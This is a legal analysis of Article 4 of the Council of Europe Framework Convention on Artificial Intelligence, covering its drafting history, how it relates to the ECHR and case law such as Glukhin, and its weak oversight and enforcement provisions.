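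The Strasbourg Court often uses other treaties to interpret the ECHR. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), Turkish courts had annulled a collective agreement between a municipality and a union of its employees. The Strasbourg Court found a violation of freedom of association, relying on conventions of the International Labour Organization, among other sources. It also considered parts of the European Social Charter that Turkey had not accepted. The Court explained that a state need not have ratified every instrument it relies on, as long as they show common ground among modern societies.

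The Court could therefore refer to the AI Convention even in a case against a state that has not ratified it. A treaty with a single ratification is still weak evidence of common ground, but 15 Council of Europe member states have signed the AI Convention, and the EU's ratification would commit another 27 through EU law once the treaty is in force. Together, these are 42 of the 46 members.

Stoyanova expects the AI Convention and human rights law to influence each other. She cites Jacques Ziller, a scholar of EU law, who wrote in 2024 that the Strasbourg Court would probably use the AI Convention as an aid to interpretation. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, she found no Strasbourg judgment on harm from the use of AI systems. She named *Glukhin* and a 2021 judgment on mass surveillance in Sweden as the closest. *Glukhin* may be closer than she suggests, because modern facial recognition would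 normally meet the AI Convention's definition of an AI system, but the Court's reasoning concerns biometric data, not AI in general.

National courts have already gone further. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag possible welfare fraud, violated Article 8 of the ECHR. The court objected in particular to the system's lack of transparency. Stoyanova cites the case as an example of innovative interpretation.

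Article 4 would probably help the Strasbourg Court less than the principles in Chapter III would. If the Court turned to Article 4 to interpret what the ECHR requires of a European police force, much of the answer would be compliance with the ECHR itself. Stoyanova similarly writes that Article 4 adds little specificity, whereas the Chapter III principles could help to develop more concrete human rights standards.

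For example, Glukhin had trouble proving that the police had used facial recognition because they did not have to record its use. In a similar future case, the Court could cite Articles 8 and 14 of the AI Convention to support reading the ECHR as requiring police to log their searches. Article 8 requires transparency and oversight, and Article 14 requires documentation of systems that could significantly affect human rights and of their relevant usage. Some Chapter III provisions would be less useful because they also refer to other law. Article 10, for instance, requires respect for the prohibition of discrimination "as provided under applicable international and domestic law".

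A government could object that the AI Convention's drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations, so the Court should not use the treaty to expand the ECHR. This is a fair argument against reading a new right into the AI Convention. It is a weaker argument against using the convention as evidence of the safeguards that European states now consider necessary, because any resulting obligation would come from the ECHR.

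### Articles 21, 22 and 27

A government might also use the AI Convention to argue for less protection under the ECHR. Some duties in Articles 14 and 15 apply only to systems that "significantly" affect human rights. Stoyanova objects that human rights law makes no such distinction, because the right to an effective remedy also covers less serious interferences, though the procedure for these may be simpler. But Article 21 preserves a Party's existing obligations, so a state could not refuse a remedy that the ECHR requires merely because an AI system's effect fell below the AI Convention's threshold.

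Article 22 allows Parties to give more protection than the AI Convention requires. A Party could ban police facial recognition at demonstrations altogether, though neither the AI Convention nor *Glukhin* clearly requires this. According to the drafters, the greater protection can come from domestic law or from existing or future international agreements. Article 53 of the ECHR likewise prevents states from using the ECHR to reduce protection under other agreements.

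Under Article 27(1), Parties may continue to apply earlier agreements between them on the same matters, including trade agreements, as long as they do so consistently with the object and purpose of the AI Convention. For example, if two Parties had a trade agreement that restricted government access to software source code, they could keep applying it, but probably not in a way that prevented a regulator from investigating whether a recruitment system discriminated.

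The second paragraph requires Parties that are EU member states to apply EU rules in their relations with each other. The same applies to other Parties to the extent that EU rules bind them, and the drafters had participants in the EU's internal market in mind. Norway participates through the European Economic Area, so some EU rules on AI could govern its relations with EU states. The priority given to EU rules must not prejudice the object and purpose of the AI Convention or its full application with other Parties, such as Canada or Japan if they ratified. It also could not displace the ECHR, which binds Norway and every EU member state separately and which Article 21 protects.

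## Does Article 4 create any new obligation?

Article 4 gives individuals no new rights, but it probably gives states some new duties about how they carry out their existing obligations. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report makes a similar distinction in paragraph 13, which states that no provision of the AI Convention "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". The same sentence describes Chapters II to VI as setting out "various legally binding obligations" that help each Party implement its existing human rights obligations, and Article 4 is in Chapter II.

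The two statements are compatible if one concerns people's rights and the other concerns governments' duties. Suppose a woman loses a flat because a landlord's screening software gave her a low score. Article 4 would not give her a right to an explanation, or any other right she lacked before. It could still require her government to check whether its law on housing discrimination works against such software, even if no earlier treaty expressly required that check.

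The disclaimer appears only in the Explanatory Report, and no clause in the treaty itself rules out new obligations. The closest is Article 21, under which nothing in the treaty may be construed as "limiting, derogating from or otherwise affecting" existing human rights and related obligations (Council of Europe). It would be odd to read Article 21 as barring new obligations, because its title is "Safeguard for existing human rights" and the drafters linked it to the aim of ensuring the highest level of protection. A government could argue that adding to an obligation also "affects" it, but a separate duty under the AI Convention would leave the older obligations as they were.

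### The case for restating existing law

Article 4 restates existing law by referring to it, partly to avoid conflict with other human rights treaties. If it had defined privacy for AI systems in its own words, European states would have had one definition in the ECHR and another in the AI Convention, and government lawyers could have argued for the weaker one. The drafters took the same approach to discrimination, choosing not to "reduce, extend or otherwise modify" any Party's obligations.

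Restating existing law also made it easier for states outside Europe to join. In 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence to examine whether a treaty was feasible. According to Stoyanova, this committee recommended a text that non-European states could accept. Its Feasibility Study of December 2020 listed three advantages of a framework convention over a more detailed one: it would avoid detailed obligations that might be premature, states would be more willing to commit to it, and it would avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation. The record so far only partly supports the claim about states' willingness to commit. Five countries outside the Council of Europe have signed, but by October 2026 no state had ratified.

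These are good reasons not to invent new rights, but weaker reasons not to spell out how existing rights apply to AI, since a treaty can do this without lowering protection elsewhere. The first published text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combined specific duties for public authorities with a clause that preserved all existing human rights.

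### The gap that Article 4 leaves open

The Feasibility Study also identified four gaps in existing law. One was that human rights instruments state rights so broadly that it can be hard to tell what they require of AI. The study proposed specifying what falls under a broader right and how people subjected to AI could invoke it. For example, Stoyanova explains, a treaty could state that the right to a fair trial includes a right to contest evidence that an AI system helped to produce. The other gaps concerned principles specific to AI, harm to society as a whole and harm across borders. Stoyanova links these to other parts of the treaty, mainly Chapter III, Article 5 and the provisions on international cooperation.

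Stoyanova thinks Article 4 leaves the gap about broad rights open, because it only refers to obligations that states already have. The drafters assumed that each Party "already has a detailed legal regime of human rights protection". She doubts that this regime can provide much detail on AI yet. For instance, it is still unsettled how close the causal link between a system and a harm must be, and which preventive measures a state must take. This makes Article 4 somewhat circular, because it relies on existing human rights law to answer these questions.

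Suppose a court keeps a defendant in custody partly because software rated him likely to reoffend, and his lawyer wants to know how often the software is wrong about people like him. The ECHR guarantees a fair hearing but does not mention error rates. A more specific treaty could have settled whether the lawyer is entitled to that information, but under Article 4 the lawyer still has to rely on the ECHR.

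How much this matters depends on how well existing human rights law can deal with AI, and Stoyanova notes that scholars disagree. Some argue that AI challenges the foundations of that law. Others, including Lorna McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng in a 2019 article, consider the law well suited to dealing with AI. If the second group is right, courts can fill in the missing detail, though it may take years of litigation.

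### What the drafts took out

The Zero Draft of 30 June 2022 was more specific. Article 6(2) required public-sector AI systems to have "an appropriate legal basis" and required a "careful preliminary consideration" of whether using them was necessary and proportionate. Human rights law already applies these tests, but only to measures that interfere with a right. Stoyanova reads the draft as assuming that any use of AI by a public authority is such an interference. Under the draft, a town council would have had to consider whether it was necessary and proportionate to use even a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection.

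That would have been a new duty, and the draft contained others. It gave people a right to human review of certain decisions. It also banned some practices outright, including public authorities' use of biometric AI to identify people or infer their emotions.

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, narrowed the provision on public authorities to systems "substantially informing decision-making". Stoyanova points out that this wording added two thresholds, because the system had to contribute to the decision and the contribution had to be substantial. The council's chatbot would have fallen outside the provision, and so might a tool that sorts case files for an official. Where the provision did apply, any resulting interference with human rights had to be in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic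 society. The draft still required an advance assessment of necessity and proportionality, but only for the use of AI to prepare laws and policies on the roles of the executive, the courts and other democratic institutions.

In July 2023 a general duty replaced these tests. Article 5 of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would have required each Party to take "the necessary measures" to ensure that AI activities were compatible with its human rights obligations under international or domestic law. The new version was broader in scope, since it covered everything from design to decommissioning and had no "substantially informing" threshold. But it no longer specified what states should check before a public authority used AI. An asterisk marked it as a proposal by the committee's chair that the committee had not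 yet discussed.

By December the text was almost final. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) already had the words "adopt or maintain measures" in what was now Article 4, and differed from the treaty mainly in using "compatible" where the treaty has "consistent". Many nearby provisions still had disputed wording in square brackets, but Article 4 had none. The negotiators had apparently agreed on it fairly easily, although every provision was still open to further scrutiny.

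The preamble changed too. The 2022 and January 2023 drafts described the treaty as a way to "fill in any legal gaps" left by existing human rights conventions. From July 2023, the preamble referred only to addressing the "specific challenges" of AI.

The reasons for these changes are unknown, because the states' negotiating positions are confidential. However, the civil liberties organisation Statewatch published some member states' comments on the Zero Draft in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. These comments might help to explain the January changes, but they could not have addressed the text that the chair replaced in July.

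Stoyanova connects the July change to the treaty's scope. Earlier drafts regulated private actors directly. Once the treaty addressed only states, the separate provisions on public authorities may have been dropped because they seemed unnecessary. This does not fully explain why the tests in those provisions were dropped too, since a treaty addressed to states could still require a legal basis for AI in the public sector.

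The drafts make it hard to argue that Article 4 requires a legal basis and a necessity test for every public-sector system. The ECHR, where it applies, would still require both for police use of face recognition. Article 16 of the treaty keeps part of the earlier idea by requiring measures to identify and assess risks and, where appropriate, to test systems before first use. But a system can pass a risk assessment without anyone having asked whether the authority needs it.

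### Article 4 compared with existing duties

On one reading, Article 4 leaves human rights as they are but requires states to check whether their laws still protect those rights when AI is involved. This is a middle position between praising the article for restating the law and criticising it for adding little. Paragraph 13 of the drafters' commentary supports this reading, as does the instruction to "take stock" in paragraph 41. Whether the reading is right depends on what a Party that already respected its human rights treaties would have to do differently.

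Article 4 would change very little about how public authorities must behave. Under general international law, a state is already responsible for its own organs, and for private bodies that exercise governmental authority or act under its direction or control. Stoyanova finds that the AI Convention follows the same rules. The Strasbourg Court has also long held that states cannot escape their obligations by delegating services to private bodies, for which she cites *Costello-Roberts v. United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment at a private school. A ministry that hired a company to screen benefit claims with a discriminatory model would therefore already put its state in breach.

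However, Article 4 would allow more states to object. Norway owes its ECHR duties to the other states that have ratified the ECHR. If Norway and Japan both ratified the AI Convention, Norway would also owe Japan a duty to have measures that keep its use of AI consistent with the ECHR, which Japan has not joined. That duty would be a legal addition, although governments rarely bring claims about how another state treats its own residents.

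Human rights law already requires states to take reasonable measures against harm by private actors, so the duty to regulate private companies is not new either. Stoyanova cites several scholars who argue that this duty includes better regulation of AI. Article 4 expressly covers the whole lifecycle of an AI system, whereas human rights cases usually start with someone who has suffered harm. But an activity can only be inconsistent with an obligation that covers it, so if no human rights obligation yet governed how a company documents its training data, Article 4 would not create one.

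The duty to review existing law is more likely to be new. Human rights law implies such a duty to some extent, because a state may be responsible for risks that it ought to have known about, so a careful government would already look for weaknesses in its laws. But whether it did so usually comes up only after someone claims that the state has violated a right. Under Article 4, a Party that had never examined whether its equality law works against discrimination by hiring software could be in breach before anyone complained.

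Only the commentary expressly mentions the review, which weakens this argument. But treaty interpreters generally try to give every provision some effect, and a duty to review would give Article 4 an effect that existing law does not clearly have. That point is not conclusive, because states sometimes restate existing law in a treaty simply to confirm it.

The reference to domestic law may be the most significant addition. A state that violates its own constitution does not normally breach international law. But Article 4 also requires consistency with human rights obligations in the Party's domestic law. According to paragraph 126 of the Explanatory Report, the treaty's references to domestic law apply only where domestic law protects people better than international law does.

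For example, suppose a country's constitution forbids courts to use software in sentencing, which no human rights treaty does. If the government introduced such software anyway, it would violate the constitution and could also breach Article 4. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in paragraph 13 that the treaty creates no new human rights obligations, because the country previously owed this duty only under its own law. However, the country could end this duty under Article 4 by lawfully removing the ban from its constitution, provided that the remaining rules met its international obligations.

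### What would follow from a breach

Under general international law, a state that breaches a treaty must stop the breach and make reparation. But the AI Convention creates no court or expert committee to rule on whether a Party has breached Article 4. It relies on meetings between governments, reports and national oversight.

Article 23 sets up the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives. It can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty, and could recommend how to carry out a review under Article 4. According to the drafters, these recommendations are not binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith. Stoyanova notes that Article 23 does not describe the Conference as an oversight body, although making recommendations arguably involves some oversight.

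The Conference has no fixed schedule. Under the treaty, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe must convene it "whenever necessary", and always when the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties requests it. The Explanatory Report treats such a request as the only way to convene a meeting, but the treaty text should prevail. The Conference can restrict a Party's participation in its work if that Party has lost its membership of the Council of Europe over a serious violation of the organisation's basic principles, but not merely because it has breached Article 4.

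Each Party must also report to the Conference, but Article 24 ties the reports to Article 3(1), on public authorities and private actors, and does not mention Article 4. This makes little difference for the public sector, because Article 3(1)(a) requires Parties to apply the whole treaty to public authorities, so a complete report would have to cover Article 4. But a Party that had chosen "other appropriate measures" for the private sector could describe those measures without discussing Article 4. The Conference could close this gap, because it decides the format of the reports. However, it must do so under its rules of procedure, which it has to adopt by consensus, so one government's sustained objection could delay those rules.

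National oversight would probably have more practical effect. Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one effective mechanism to oversee compliance with the treaty, including Article 4. The mechanism must be independent and impartial, and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A Party could give the task to its data protection authority, equality body or human rights institution. That body could tell a government that its law on police surveillance did not adequately cover face recognition, without waiting for someone to bring a case.

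The negotiators weakened this provision too, as Stoyanova shows. The Zero Draft provided for national supervisory authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system. The negotiators dropped the link to bans in the January 2023 draft, replaced "authorities" with "mechanisms" in the July draft, and removed the reference to supervision in the December draft. The drafters' commentary on the final text allows oversight functions within government bodies if they are sufficiently distant from those they oversee. Stoyanova adds that the commentary mentions distance from the executive and the legislature, but not from companies.

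She contrasts Article 26 with the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, under which supervisory authorities can issue decisions on violations, impose administrative sanctions and take part in legal proceedings. Article 26 lists no such powers. A Party could comply by setting up a well-funded body that investigates and publishes findings but cannot order anyone to switch off a system.

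Another Party could raise a breach of Article 4 under Article 29, the dispute settlement clause, but the states involved would have to agree on the procedure, so neither could force the other before a court or an arbitrator. The treaty allows no reservations except the one for federal states, so a government that thought Article 4 added nothing could argue for that reading but could not use a reservation to make its ratification conditional on it.
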